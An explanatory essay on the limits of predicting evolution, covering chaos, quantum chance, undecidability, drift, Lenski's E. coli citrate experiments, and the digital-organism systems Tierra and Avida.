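# Can the outcome of artificial evolution be predicted? Chance, quantum effects and the limits of foresight

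## What it would mean to predict an evolving system

Evolution is change in a population over generations. It takes place wherever members of the population differ (variation), offspring tend to resemble their parents (inheritance), and some variants survive and reproduce better than others (selection). The biologist Richard Lewontin stressed in *The Units of Selection* (1970) how general these conditions are. Anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its differences may evolve, whether it is an animal, a cell or a loose molecule.

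Lewontin's simplest example was RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, multiplying in a test tube. A group led by the biologist Sol Spiegelman mixed RNA's building blocks with a copying enzyme and added a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, and under some conditions the faulty copies multiplied faster than the original. When the experimenters added a substance that interferes with copying, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double in number, while one mutant, which they had not designed, took 2.0. Without the substance, both doubled every minute.

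Artificial evolution is variation, inheritance and selection in a system that people set up, such as a flask of bacteria, a computer program or a population of AI systems. People decide how it starts and often what counts as success, but nobody specifies the result in advance. How much of that result could anyone predict, and would a forecaster with perfect instruments and far more intelligence than any person do better?

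### Novelty and drift

Some evolving systems stop changing. A program that evolves bus timetables, for example, may reach one that no small change improves, and stay there. Open-ended evolution keeps producing new forms instead of settling down or repeating. Packard and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, describe the field as the study of "the creative production of ongoing novelty". *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) points out that the label implies some evolution is not open-ended. Researchers have not agreed on a definition, according to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025), which calls life on Earth only "effectively open-ended" on geological timescales.

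Novelty also comes in degrees, which matter to a forecaster. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018) distinguishes three. A new vertebrate species with a different number of vertebrae is an exploratory novelty, because the existing description of the system already allows for it. Legs, in a simulated world where every creature so far has slithered, are an expansive novelty, because they are a new way of doing something familiar (moving forward over land). Flight in a world of ground-dwellers is a transformational novelty, because it doesn't fit even the familiar categories.

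Besides selection, populations change through genetic drift, which is change caused by chance in who survives and reproduces. Biologists and philosophers still argue over its exact definition, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates it with a blindfolded person drawing coloured balls from an urn. If half the balls in a very large urn are red, the share of red in a draw of 32 balls will typically miss one half by about nine percentage points. In a draw of 32,000, it will typically miss by about 0.3 points. Drift is therefore strongest in small populations.

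In 1956 the geneticist Peter Buri published an experiment on genetic drift in 105 separate populations of fruit flies. Each population had 16 flies in every generation, and so 32 copies of a gene with two variants, distinguishable by eye colour. Buri kept the populations under constant conditions for 19 generations, according to lecture slides from the University of Mainz (2013). Many populations lost one variant altogether, though not all lost the same one, and nobody could have predicted which variant a given population would lose. The overall pattern is more predictable because, as *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* explains, drift reliably reduces variety within populations and makes separate populations grow apart.

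A biologist can call drift random without claiming that its events have no causes. When someone draws a ball blindfolded, the result has causes, such as the position of the hand and the order of the balls, but they are unrelated to the ball's colour.

### Laplace's predictor and four ways to defeat it

The French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace called chance "only the expression of our ignorance of the true causes" in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), which grew out of a lecture of 1795. He thought that a molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's, and that the difference lies in what people know. He imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and that could do the calculations. To it, "nothing would be uncertain", past or future.

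The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* reports that, based on nineteenth- and twentieth-century mathematics, no such being could have the computing power it needs if it were part of a world like ours. The thought experiment is still useful because it sets aside every practical obstacle and lets us ask what uncertainty would remain. Four things can cause such a predictor, or a more modest one, to fail.

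The most ordinary obstacle to prediction is an imperfectly known starting state. Every real measurement has limited precision, and nobody has a complete list of the molecules in a flask. This problem comes only from ignorance, so Laplace's being, which knows the starting state exactly, would not have it.

Chaos is the rapid growth of small differences in a system that follows fixed rules. A predictor with perfect knowledge could still forecast a chaotic system, because the rules determine everything that happens. With anything less, even a very small gap in knowledge grows, often quickly, until the forecast is useless. Chaos, too, is therefore a problem of ignorance, but one that more effort reduces very slowly, as the arithmetic below shows.

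Quantum indeterminacy may go deeper. On the usual account of quantum theory, the fullest possible description of a radium atom does not determine when the atom will decay. It gives only the odds. Whether those odds reflect ignorance is an open dispute:

- On the once-standard Copenhagen view, measurement makes a quantum state "collapse" to one result at random, so the chance is real.
- On the many-worlds view no collapse ever happens and the theory is fully deterministic. That is small comfort to a forecaster, since every outcome occurs in some branch of the world.
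- On the theory that the physicist David Bohm published in 1952, particles always have definite positions, and the odds come from not knowing them.

Bohm's version restores the determinism Laplace assumed, but under a condition it normally assumes, its testable predictions match those of the Copenhagen view exactly, so people in a Bohmian world could predict only the same probabilities. Physicists have not yet extended it to the whole of modern particle theory. Bell's theorem, which matters for the case of DNA mutation, limits what the hidden facts in any such theory could be like. The three views are much the same for practical forecasting and differ only over what Laplace's being could know.

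The last obstacle would remain even if the other three vanished. Some classes of question are undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can correctly answer every question in the class. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2018) considers systems whose rules and starting state are finite, exact and completely known, with no missing information, chaos-amplified error or quantum chance. A predictor can run a given computer program for a million steps and see what state it has reached, but no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever halt. This limit is hard to describe as ignorance, because the predictor already has every fact about how the system starts and runs.

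Observation may sometimes be unable to distinguish fixed rules from real chance. The philosopher Patrick Suppes argued, from theorems by the mathematician Donald Ornstein, that certain processes fit a deterministic description and a chancy one equally well, however many observations anyone makes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy urges care with this conclusion because a process that looks random when checked coarsely and seldom can look thoroughly regular when checked finely and often.

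### How fast an error grows

In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting state grows on average like this:

error(t) = error(0) × e^(kt)

Here error(0) is the initial error, t is the time elapsed, e is 2.718..., and k is the growth rate. The rate k is a property of the system and, as *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) notes, does not depend on how precisely anyone can measure. Physicists call k the Lyapunov exponent and 1/k the Lyapunov time, which is the time an error takes to grow by a factor of e.

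The formula leads directly to a limit on forecasting. Pick the largest error that still leaves a forecast worth having, and call it the tolerance. The forecast fails at the time T when the error reaches that size:

tolerance = error(0) × e^(kT)

Divide both sides by error(0) and take the natural logarithm:

T = (1/k) × ln(tolerance / error(0))

If the tolerance equals the error of guessing from long-run averages, T is the prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than that guess. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) obtains the horizon by the same reasoning.

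If the starting measurement becomes ten times more precise, the ratio inside the logarithm grows tenfold, and T grows by ln(10)/k, or about 2.3 Lyapunov times. Each further tenfold improvement extends the forecast by only that same amount.

Astronomy was Laplace's main example of predictability, but it also provides a good example of unpredictability. In *Is the Solar System Stable?* (2012), the astronomer Jacques Laskar describes calculations in which the inner planets move chaotically, with a Lyapunov time of about five million years. Errors grow roughly tenfold every ten million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's starting position becomes 150 metres after ten million years and 150 million kilometres, about the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after a hundred million. The first row below is Laskar's, and the others follow from the formula.

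| Error in the Earth's starting position | Time until it reaches 150 million km |
|---|---|
| 15 metres | 100 million years |
| 1.5 metres | 110 million years |
| 15 centimetres | 120 million years |
| 1.5 centimetres | 130 million years |
| 0.015 millimetres | 160 million years |

Physicists expect ordinary notions of distance to break down at around 10^-35 metres. Even if astronomers could measure the Earth's position that accurately, by the same arithmetic they could predict its future position for only about 460 million of the roughly five billion years the Sun has left.

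The formula describes an average rate, and it applies only while the error is small compared with the system. It also assumes that k is the same for errors of every size, which is doubtful for the weather. The forecast horizon depends on the size of the starting error as well. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* repeats a common rule that useful forecasts end after two or three Lyapunov times, but this rule assumes a starting error of 5 to 14 per cent of the tolerance. Forecasts of the planets last for about twenty Lyapunov times because astronomers start with errors that are tiny compared with the size of an orbit.

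### Exact, statistical and directional prediction

So far "predict" has meant saying which particular states a system will pass through. This is exact prediction, the most demanding kind. A casino makes money even though no manager can say where the ball will land on the next spin of a roulette wheel.

The manager has statistical prediction, which means knowing the correct odds of each outcome over many runs. A standard American wheel has 38 pockets, 18 of them red. A one-dollar bet on red wins 18 times in 38 and loses 20 times in 38, so the house makes an average of 5.3 cents per bet. Over a hundred such bets, luck typically moves that average by about ten cents in either direction, which is enough to put the house behind. Over a million bets, it typically moves the average by about a tenth of a cent.

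A casino knows the odds on its roulette wheel very well but its yearly margin only fairly well, partly because the margin also depends on things that can't be calculated from the wheel's pockets, such as how long people stay at the table. The share of gambled money that a casino retains, called the "hold percentage", can vary considerably even over a whole year, according to the UNLV Center for Gaming Research's *Nevada Table Games* (2026). At blackjack, Nevada casinos held 14.82 per cent in November 2025 and 12.18 per cent in December, according to the Nevada Gaming Control Board's monthly *Gaming Revenue Report*. For all of 2025 the figure was 12.86 per cent. Roulette players lost 19.6 per cent in 2023 and 23.7 per cent in 2002, according to figures in the Las Vegas Review-Journal. These losses are well above 5.3 per cent because players bet the same money many times before they leave.

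To make a directional prediction is to say what kind of trait or result will be favoured, without saying how or when it will arise. Someone who has never counted the pockets on a roulette wheel can still predict that the casino will make money over a year. Laplace thought the profits of lotteries were as certain as the products of farming because, he argued, a constant cause, however slight, prevails over irregular ones in the long run. In an evolving population, selection can act as the constant cause and drift as one of the irregular ones.

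It is sometimes possible to predict the direction of evolution without knowing the odds of particular events, and vice versa. In Spiegelman's test tube, a chemist could reasonably have expected RNA resistant to the added substance to spread, without any idea of the odds of a particular mutation. For Buri's flies, the theory of drift gives the odds of every possible count of a variant after 19 generations, but no reason to expect one variant to do better than the other.

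Statistical predictions can also reach much further ahead than exact ones. Beyond a hundred million years, a single calculated path for the planets is only one possibility among many. So Laskar computed 1,000 solutions with very slightly different starts, each covering five billion years, and found that Mercury's orbit became extremely elongated in about 1 per cent of them. When he left Einstein's correction to Newton's gravity out of the equations, the orbit became even more elongated in more than half the solutions. The odds can therefore be estimated without an exact starting state, but omitting an apparently small part of the physical laws can make them badly wrong.

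Unlike casinos and planets, open-ended evolution may have no complete list of possible outcomes, which one needs in order to give odds. A coin toss has two possible outcomes, and the count of a variant in Buri's populations could be anything from 0 to 32. Scientific American's *The Limits of Scientific Prediction* argues that no such list exists for evolution at large, because old parts keep acquiring new uses. For example, some early fish had lungs that happened to affect how well the fish floated, and these lungs later evolved into swim bladders, organs that control buoyancy. The article contends that biologists can explain that change afterwards, but that nobody could have listed all such uses beforehand.

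The argument is good against forecasts of what future organs will be for. It is weaker against Laplace's being, which would track particles and need no list of uses, and weaker still against broad forecasts of direction, such as "these animals will get better at staying at their chosen depth". It also matters less in small artificial systems, where the designer may have fixed the possible forms in advance.

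Each case that follows therefore raises three questions: could anyone predict the exact course, could anyone give the odds of different outcomes, and could anyone name the direction of change? The odds are usually the hardest to check, because we see only one run of history. Bacteria are a good starting point because biologists can freeze them, thaw them and rerun evolution from the same point.

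## Bacteria in twelve flasks: how repeatable evolution is in the laboratory

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued against predictability with a thought experiment in *Wonderful Life* (1989). He imagined rewinding the tape of life to some point in the distant past, erasing everything that happened afterwards, and letting the tape run again. He expected any replay to go "down a pathway radically different from the road actually taken" (quoted in Plucain, Suau and colleagues, 2016, *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*). His reason was contingency, the dependence of a later outcome on earlier events that could have gone otherwise.

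*Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* notes that biologists use "contingency" in two ways. It can mean that populations in the same state may evolve differently, or that a population's fate may depend on its earlier state. Knowing the starting state exactly would account for the second, but would not by itself explain why identical populations diverge.

Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, replied that selection leaves organisms few good options, so "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". The evidence is convergence, in which similar results evolve independently from different starting points or in separate runs. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, gives many examples, including flight, which evolved at least twice, and possibly four times, among the theropods, the mostly two-legged dinosaurs from which birds descend.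 Madagascar's poisonous frogs evolved separately from the poison-arrow frogs of the American tropics but closely resemble them.

Convergence is weaker evidence of repeatability when the converging animals already have a lot in common. Theropods, for example, already had two-legged bodies and, in many cases, feathers. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, points out that shared history can narrow the options, so repetition may be a product of contingency. History may also affect only when a trait evolves. Blount describes research on bryozoans, small colonial sea animals, in which two new structures could evolve only from spines that had evolved earlier. The structures appeared 22 and 33 million years after the spines, but they then evolved several times independently.

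### Lenski's twelve populations

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began a small version of Gould's experiment of rerunning the history of life. He started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone, identical except for a harmless genetic marker in half of them. Every day someone moves 1 per cent of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose, and the bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the next transfer. That takes about 6.6 doublings, or generations, and the bacteria have now been through more than 80,000.

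The founding strain is asexual, and the flasks are isolated from each other, so all variation comes from new mutations. Temperature and food are the same throughout. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes a sample of each population. The frozen bacteria remain alive, so biologists can make ancestors compete with their descendants. They can also run a replay experiment, in which they restart evolution several times from the same frozen sample to see whether the same thing happens. Researchers have since run replay experiments with evolving software.

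Blount reports that all twelve populations adapted quickly at first and then more slowly. They all evolved to grow faster on glucose, start growing sooner after each transfer and have larger cells, and they all lost the ability to live on the sugar ribose. At least three genes mutated in every population, although most genes had not mutated in any. But when the same gene mutated in several populations, the exact mutation almost always differed.

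A biologist in 1988 could safely have predicted that the bacteria would grow faster on glucose. After sequencing bacteria from a few flasks, they could also have named some genes likely to have changed in the other flasks, but not which DNA letters within those genes.

The populations also differed in traits that were under little selection. After 2,000 generations, the change in performance varied about a hundred times more among populations on maltose and lactose, sugars absent from the flasks, than on glucose. Four of the populations evolved faults in DNA repair, which made them mutate much faster than the rest.

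### Citrate

The liquid in the flasks also contains citrate, about twelve molecules for each molecule of glucose. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, trace this amount to a 1950 recipe, in which extra citrate made penicillin work better in a particular kind of test. Other laboratories copied the recipe for other purposes without changing the amount. *E. coli* can't normally grow on citrate when oxygen is present, because it doesn't bring citrate into the cell, and microbiologists use this inability to help identify the species.

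On 25 January 2003 a member of the laboratory noticed that one flask was much cloudier than the others. Earlier cloudy flasks had always been contaminated, so the researchers threw the population away and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks the flask was cloudy again. The bacteria were *E. coli* with that population's earlier mutations, and they were living on citrate. Bacteria that could use citrate weakly first appear in the sample frozen at generation 31,500, and no other population has evolved the ability.

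By then each population had produced billions of mutations, enough to try every change of a single DNA letter many times over. Citrate use might have come from an extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time. It might instead have been contingent on earlier mutations in that flask, which made the final step possible or much more likely. In replays, bacteria from any generation should evolve citrate use equally often if only rarity mattered, but later generations should do so more often if earlier mutations mattered.

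Blount ran three sets of replays with bacteria from different points in the flask's history:

| Set-up | Number of replays | New citrate users | Earliest generation that produced one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily transfers for about 3,700 generations | 72 | 4 | 30,500 |
| Plates with citrate as food, kept for 59 days | 340 | 5 | 32,000 |
| Larger populations on the same kind of plate, kept for 45 days | 2,800 | 8 | 20,000 |

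To check whether this pattern could be luck, Blount had a computer shuffle the results among the replays a million times for each experiment. If generation made no difference, the probability of citrate users coming from founders this late was 0.9 per cent in the first experiment, 0.07 per cent in the second and 8 per cent in the third. For the three experiments combined, it was below 0.01 per cent. About 17 trillion cells of the ancestor and of strains from the first 15,000 generations produced no citrate users. Even in the later strains, fewer than one cell division in a trillion produced one.

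*Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) then identified the mutation. *E. coli* has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is inactive when oxygen is present. In the cloudy flask, the duplication of a stretch of DNA containing *citT* had put one copy of the gene next to a genetic switch that works in oxygen.

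Three family lines had coexisted in that flask for more than 10,000 generations before one of them began using citrate. In the replays, 8 of 37 strains from the successful line produced citrate users, compared with 2 of 55 and 2 of 97 from the others. This suggests that at least two earlier mutations helped, one shared by all three lines and another found only in the successful line.

### Why the order of mutations matters

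A mutation's effect can depend on which other mutations are present, which biologists call epistasis. An earlier mutation can therefore make a later one useful, useless or harmful. If one mutation makes bacteria grow 1.05 times as fast and another 1.02 times, and their effects are independent, bacteria with both grow 1.05 × 1.02 = 1.071 times as fast. Any other result is epistasis. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* links this to Gould by explaining that if all mutations had independent effects on fitness, later ones would not depend on earlier ones, and history would not matter in this way.

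Blount and colleagues tested for epistasis by inserting many copies of the new DNA for using citrate into different strains. A strain from the successful line grew well on citrate, while the ancestor and strains from the other two lines grew poorly.

Leon and colleagues used a single copy, as in the original mutation, and found that its effect varied between strains. The mutation gave the 1988 ancestor an advantage of about 1 per cent, close to the smallest difference the test could detect. In the strain where citrate use evolved, the advantage was 2.4 per cent. But of 23 other strains from the same flask, it reduced the fitness of 11, five of them by more than 20 per cent.

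So the first step towards citrate use was probably slightly helpful from the beginning. Leon and colleagues think it failed early on because mutations that improved growth on glucose were much more beneficial, and bacteria carrying those took over. Some of these bacteria had genes that made citrate use harmful. Weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve only after further mutations had removed the harm and adaptation had slowed. Forecasting this would have required knowing how competing bacteria were adapting as well as which genes the future citrate users had.

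### How quickly citrate use can evolve

The strongest challenge to this account came from a laboratory where citrate use evolved within weeks. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) reported 46 citrate-using mutants that evolved independently. They either gave *E. coli* citrate as its only food or transferred the bacteria weekly instead of daily, which left the bacteria with little but citrate to eat for days. The first mutations took as few as 12 generations, and improvements followed within 100. The researchers concluded that the rarity of Lenski's mutant was "an artifact of the experimental conditions".

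The timing of transfers matters. When Blount and colleagues engineered a strain with one active copy of *citT*, it began to grow on citrate more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out. Daily transfers don't leave enough time for that growth to start, but a week between transfers does.

Yet long exposure to citrate doesn't remove the effect of history. Blount's plates also contained citrate, and after 45 days or more the ancestor had still produced no mutants that could grow on it. One difference is that weekly transfers let bacteria keep multiplying on small amounts of other food, whereas bacteria on the plates mostly starved.

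The argument resumed in 2025. Root-Bernstein and Bernstein had compared Lenski's results with a computer model they called "evolutionary poker", and said that citrate use requires mutations affecting two transport proteins. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, replied that this is true only of strain B, which Lenski used.

The protein that brings citrate into the cell sends another useful substance, such as succinate, out. A second protein can recover the succinate, but strain B can't switch it on because a regulatory gene is broken. That gene works in another common strain, K-12. Minnich and Hovde moved the citrate mutation into ordinary K-12 bacteria and found that the bacteria could use citrate without any preparatory mutations. They argue that if Lenski had chosen K-12, the bacteria in all twelve flasks would probably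 have quickly evolved the ability to use citrate. In 2016 they wrote that Lenski's experiments "negate Gould's theory of contingency", but by 2025 they allowed that Gould might be right in other cases.

The broken gene can't explain most of the delay. The 2016 list of mutants includes ten from strain B, six of them from Lenski's own founding strain, and all ten had appeared by day 63. With weekly transfers, that is about 60 generations, compared with 31,500 in Lenski's experiment. Even if the broken gene did make the difference between weeks and decades, the outcome would still depend on a historical accident that happened before 1988.

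Conway Morris accepts that the citrate result shows real contingency, but calls it "of only parochial relevance". Most other microbes can use citrate, and some *E. coli* in nature can too, because they carry genes for it on small loops of DNA called plasmids. Predicting that some microbe will eventually exploit a plentiful food is therefore much safer than predicting that this population will do so by a given date.

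### A replay that came out differently

Bacteria that couldn't use citrate survived beside the citrate users for more than 10,000 generations, partly by feeding on their waste, but disappeared between generations 43,500 and 44,000. In *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) suspected that the citrate users had evolved into better competitors. If so, the extinction should have happened again in most replays that began just before it.

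Turner and colleagues ran 20 replays from generation 43,500 and 20 more from generation 40,000, each lasting 500 generations. The type that couldn't use citrate survived in all 40. It could also re-establish itself among citrate users from after the extinction. Drift probably didn't cause the extinction, because thousands of these bacteria should have survived each daily transfer. The researchers concluded that some accidental disturbance in the laboratory had killed them. Even a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the bacteria could not have predicted the extinction without also knowing about the disturbance in advance.

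### Adaptation, chance and history

In 1995 Michael Travisano, Lenski and two colleagues published a way to measure how much each influence matters. Start several populations from each of several different founders, let them all evolve under the same conditions, and measure a trait at the end. The result for each population has three parts:

result = overall average + effect of the founder + deviation of that population

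Adaptation is the change in the overall average since the start. History is the variation due to different founders. Chance is the variation among populations with the same founder, after allowing for measurement error. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* defines history the same way and counts both mutation and drift as chance.

In a hypothetical experiment, two founders score 10 and 20 on a growth test. After evolution, three populations from the lower-scoring founder score 48, 50 and 52, and three from the other score 58, 60 and 62. The average has risen from 15 to 55, so adaptation accounts for a gain of 40. History accounts for the difference of 10 between the groups, which is the same as at the start. Chance accounts for the variation within each group, about 2 points either side of the group's average. If both groups had ended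 near 55, adaptation would have erased the founders' difference.

A forecaster who can identify a population's founder can allow for the effects of history, but chance remains unless the forecaster can also predict which mutations occur and which bacteria survive.

Plucain and colleagues used a similar design to test whether past environments affect later evolution. They grew four populations of *E. coli* in each of four environments for 1,000 generations, then moved all sixteen to one new environment for another 1,000. Fitness in the new environment depended strongly on the old one. For example, populations that had lived on acetate improved far more than those that had lived on glucose. But the old environment had no detectable effect on which genes mutated after the move. Only five genes or groups of genes mutated repeatedly in that phase, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest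 effect. In the virus study, by contrast, history had a detectable effect on the genes but not on the traits. A forecast may therefore succeed for a trait and fail for the genes behind it, or the other way round.

### Predicting the genes

The highest rates of genetic repetition come from bacteria under severe and prolonged stress. In July 2015 a laboratory in Israel put *E. coli* into five flasks of rich broth and never fed them again, so the survivors live on the remains of dead cells. Zion, Katz and Hershberg (2024), in *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism*, sequenced 637 bacterial clones from the first six years. Excluding clones with unusually high mutation rates, about 88.5 per cent of mutations were in stretches of DNA that had mutated in at least two flasks, although those stretches make up only 5.7 per cent of the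 genome. One mutation became established early in all five flasks and had fallen below detection in all of them by day 127.

The same data contain many signs of contingency. About a third of the repeatedly mutated stretches tended to change together with at least one other. In 294 of the 351 most reliable pairs, the mutations also appeared to occur in a fixed order. This kind of contingency makes evolution easier to predict, because the later mutation becomes more likely once the earlier one has occurred. The evidence is a statistical association, though. Stronger proof would require engineering the mutations separately and together, as researchers did for citrate.

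It is harder to predict how a species will evolve when nobody has tested it. Pentz, Biswas and colleagues tried this in *Extending evolutionary forecasts across bacterial species* (2024), using *Pseudomonas* bacteria in unshaken tubes. Oxygen is plentiful only near the surface, where mutants that stick together can form a mat. The group had published eight predictions in 2021, based on work with two species, about how others would evolve. It now tested those predictions on two more distant relatives, *P. syringae* and *P. savastanoi*.

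Mat-forming mutants appeared in 32 of 100 populations of *P. syringae* and 37 of 90 of *P. savastanoi*. The mutations were in the predicted gene groups in 30 of the 32 and 34 of the 37. *P. savastanoi* has only one of the three gene groups that dominated in the original species, so there were fewer ways for its forecast to be wrong.

Predictions about individual genes were less accurate. The group had expected many mutations in *wspF*, because the gene inhibits mat formation and almost any damage to it should lift that inhibition, but none of the 69 mutants had one. When Pentz and colleagues made *wspF* mutants, they grew in the tubes' populations but lost to other mat-formers. The model correctly predicted that *wspF* mutations could produce a mat, but it didn't predict how well those mutants would compete in a new species.

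In *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence*, Jiang, Pennell and Sallan (2026) simulated evolution to examine when different lineages should arrive at the same genetic solution. The simulated lineages had 50 regulatory genes, which control the activity of other genes. Each regulator could influence several traits, and selection favoured particular values of those traits. They measured complexity as the number of traits under selection.

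This works like solving simultaneous equations. If x + y must equal 10, many pairs work, including 5 and 5 or 9 and 1. If x − y must also equal 2, only 6 and 4 work. Likewise, if selection acts on few traits, many combinations of regulator activity can satisfy it. If it acts on as many traits as there are regulators, there is at most one solution. In the simulations, lineages that started out different generally became more alike in their regulators as the number of selected traits rose. Lineages with a common ancestor first became more varied, then more alike. Both effects weakened when the regulators' influence on the traits could also evolve.

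Complex traits may therefore have a more predictable genetic basis than simple ones, provided that a lineage can evolve them at all. The simulated lineages generally ended up less fit when they had more traits to satisfy. The result also depends on many genes being able to substitute for one another. When only one available gene can produce a trait, even a simple trait can have a predictable genetic basis. For example, citrate use is a simple trait, and Van Hofwegen and colleagues obtained no citrate users from bacteria that lacked *citT*.

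## Digital organisms: replaying evolution inside a computer

Digital organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for memory and processor time. An experimenter can save a whole population, restart it hundreds of times and, if necessary, repeat a run exactly, including every copying error. Biologists can restart bacteria from a frozen sample, but they can't make the same mutations happen again.

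### Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the ecologist Thomas Ray (1991) described Tierra, an early system of this kind. A random change to ordinary machine code almost always breaks the program, so Ray designed a simulated computer with a language of only 32 instructions, in which such changes break programs less often. Its programs find a piece of code by searching nearby memory for a matching pattern instead of using an exact address.

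Ray wrote a single ancestor program of 80 instructions and put it into a memory with room for 60,000. The program finds its own beginning and end, works out its length, reserves a block of memory that size and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then becomes a separate program. The whole process takes about 800 steps. Tierra gives each program a little processor time in turn and starts deleting programs once the memory is 80 per cent full. It generally deletes the oldest first, but programs that make errors are deleted sooner.

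Variation comes from random changes to the code. About one bit (a single 0 or 1) flips for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Bits elsewhere in the memory flip more rarely, and instructions occasionally give a slightly wrong result.

The ancestor could do nothing except copy itself. But programs in Tierra can read and run each other's code, although they can't overwrite it, and evolution made use of this in ways that Ray had not written in:

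| Type | Instructions in Ray's example | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copied itself |
| Parasite | 45 | Ran the copying code of a nearby host |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copied itself, and the 45-instruction parasite died out beside it |
| New parasite | 51 | Survived alongside the resistant host |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Copied itself, and also took over the processors of parasites that ran its code |
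| Social hyper-parasite | 61 | Copied itself only when next to similar programs |
| Cheater | 27 | Sat between social programs and captured their processors |

"I had no idea that Tierra would get all these different types," Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger. The smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor.

Someone who studied the ancestor's code closely could have predicted the first parasite. One flipped bit in instruction 42 turns the pattern that marks the copying code into the pattern that marks the end of the program. The program then measures its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, and its offspring lack the copying code. The ancestor has 400 bits, so at Ray's error rates this bit should flip about once in 5,000 to 12,500 copies. At about 800 steps per copy, that is once every 4 to 10 million steps. Other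 errors can also produce parasites, and in Ray's runs parasites typically appeared within the first few million steps.

The cheater would have been much harder to predict, because it could thrive only after social programs had become common, and those became common only after hyper-parasites had driven the ordinary parasites to extinction.

Ray's longest runs favoured neither large nor small programs. Programs of about 80 instructions dominated for the first 178 million to 1.44 billion steps, depending on the run. Programs of roughly 400 to 800 instructions then took over within one or two million steps. After watching a few runs, an observer could have predicted this change but still misjudged its timing by a factor of eight.

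### Avida

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida at the California Institute of Technology in 1993, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. In *Digital Evolution*, Adami recalls wanting an experimental system comparable to Lenski's bacteria. In early versions, the digital organisms sometimes evolved in strange directions overnight because of software bugs, which meant the designers did not fully know the system's rules.

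An Avida organism is also a self-copying program, but the experimenter can reward it with more processor time for computing logic functions. The function AND, for example, compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives a 1 only where both have a 1, so 1100 and 1010 give 1000. In the *Avida-ED Quick Start User Manual*, the guide to a classroom version of Avida, Pennock estimates that the simplest function needs at least 6 instructions and the hardest at least 19.

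Fitness in Avida is the speed at which a program runs, divided by the number of instructions it must carry out to produce one offspring. The experimenter chooses which functions to reward, so it is easy to predict that programs will tend to evolve those functions. It is much harder to predict which functions a particular population will evolve, or what code it will use.

### How long the past lasts

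The method biologists used to separate adaptation, chance and history in bacteria also works in Avida. Bundy, Ofria and Lenski (2021) used it in *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms* to test whether a longer evolutionary history is harder to overcome.

Bundy and colleagues started ten populations from one ancestor, a program of 100 instructions that could copy itself but could not compute any logic functions. The populations evolved for 500,000 updates (Avida's unit of time), or about 66,000 generations on average, in a world that rewarded 38 functions. The researchers took the most common program from each population after 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 updates. They used each of these 30 programs to found ten new populations in each of two new worlds, and the resulting 600 populations evolved for another 100,000 updates. One world rewarded the 38 old functions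 and 38 new ones, while the other rewarded only the new ones.

In the world with only new rewards, adaptation always contributed more to fitness than history did. Even when the founders' past was five times as long as the new phase, adaptation overtook history within a few thousand updates.

In the world that kept the old rewards, it mattered much more how long the populations had already evolved. Adaptation contributed several times as much as history after a short past, but history contributed as much as adaptation, or slightly more, after the longest. Programs kept earning rewards for what they could already do, so old differences between populations persisted, and programs with a long past had fewer of the old functions left to discover.

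This contrast between the two worlds appeared in the descendants of all ten original populations. If it were due to chance, each population would have been equally likely to show the opposite contrast, and the probability of all ten differing in the same direction would have been 2 in 1,024.

Genome length, the number of instructions in a program, behaved differently from fitness. In the first phase, seven populations ended up with slightly longer genomes than the ancestor and three with somewhat shorter ones. In the new environments, adaptation had almost no effect on length, while the differences in length between founders persisted and chance produced further differences.

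Wagenaar and Adami had already found, in *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, that adaptation matters more, and history less, when the old and new environments are dissimilar. To forecast fitness in a dissimilar environment, it therefore helps most to know which traits that environment favors. When the environments are similar, a forecaster also needs to know the population's history. For forecasting genome length, history is almost the only useful information.

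Some features of the code are more repeatable than its length. *Robust monomer-distribution biosignatures in evolving digital biota* (2011) reports that evolved Avida populations end up with similar proportions of each instruction, even when researchers greatly change how often mutation supplies it. Instructions needed for logic functions become common, and some that often kill the program stay rare.

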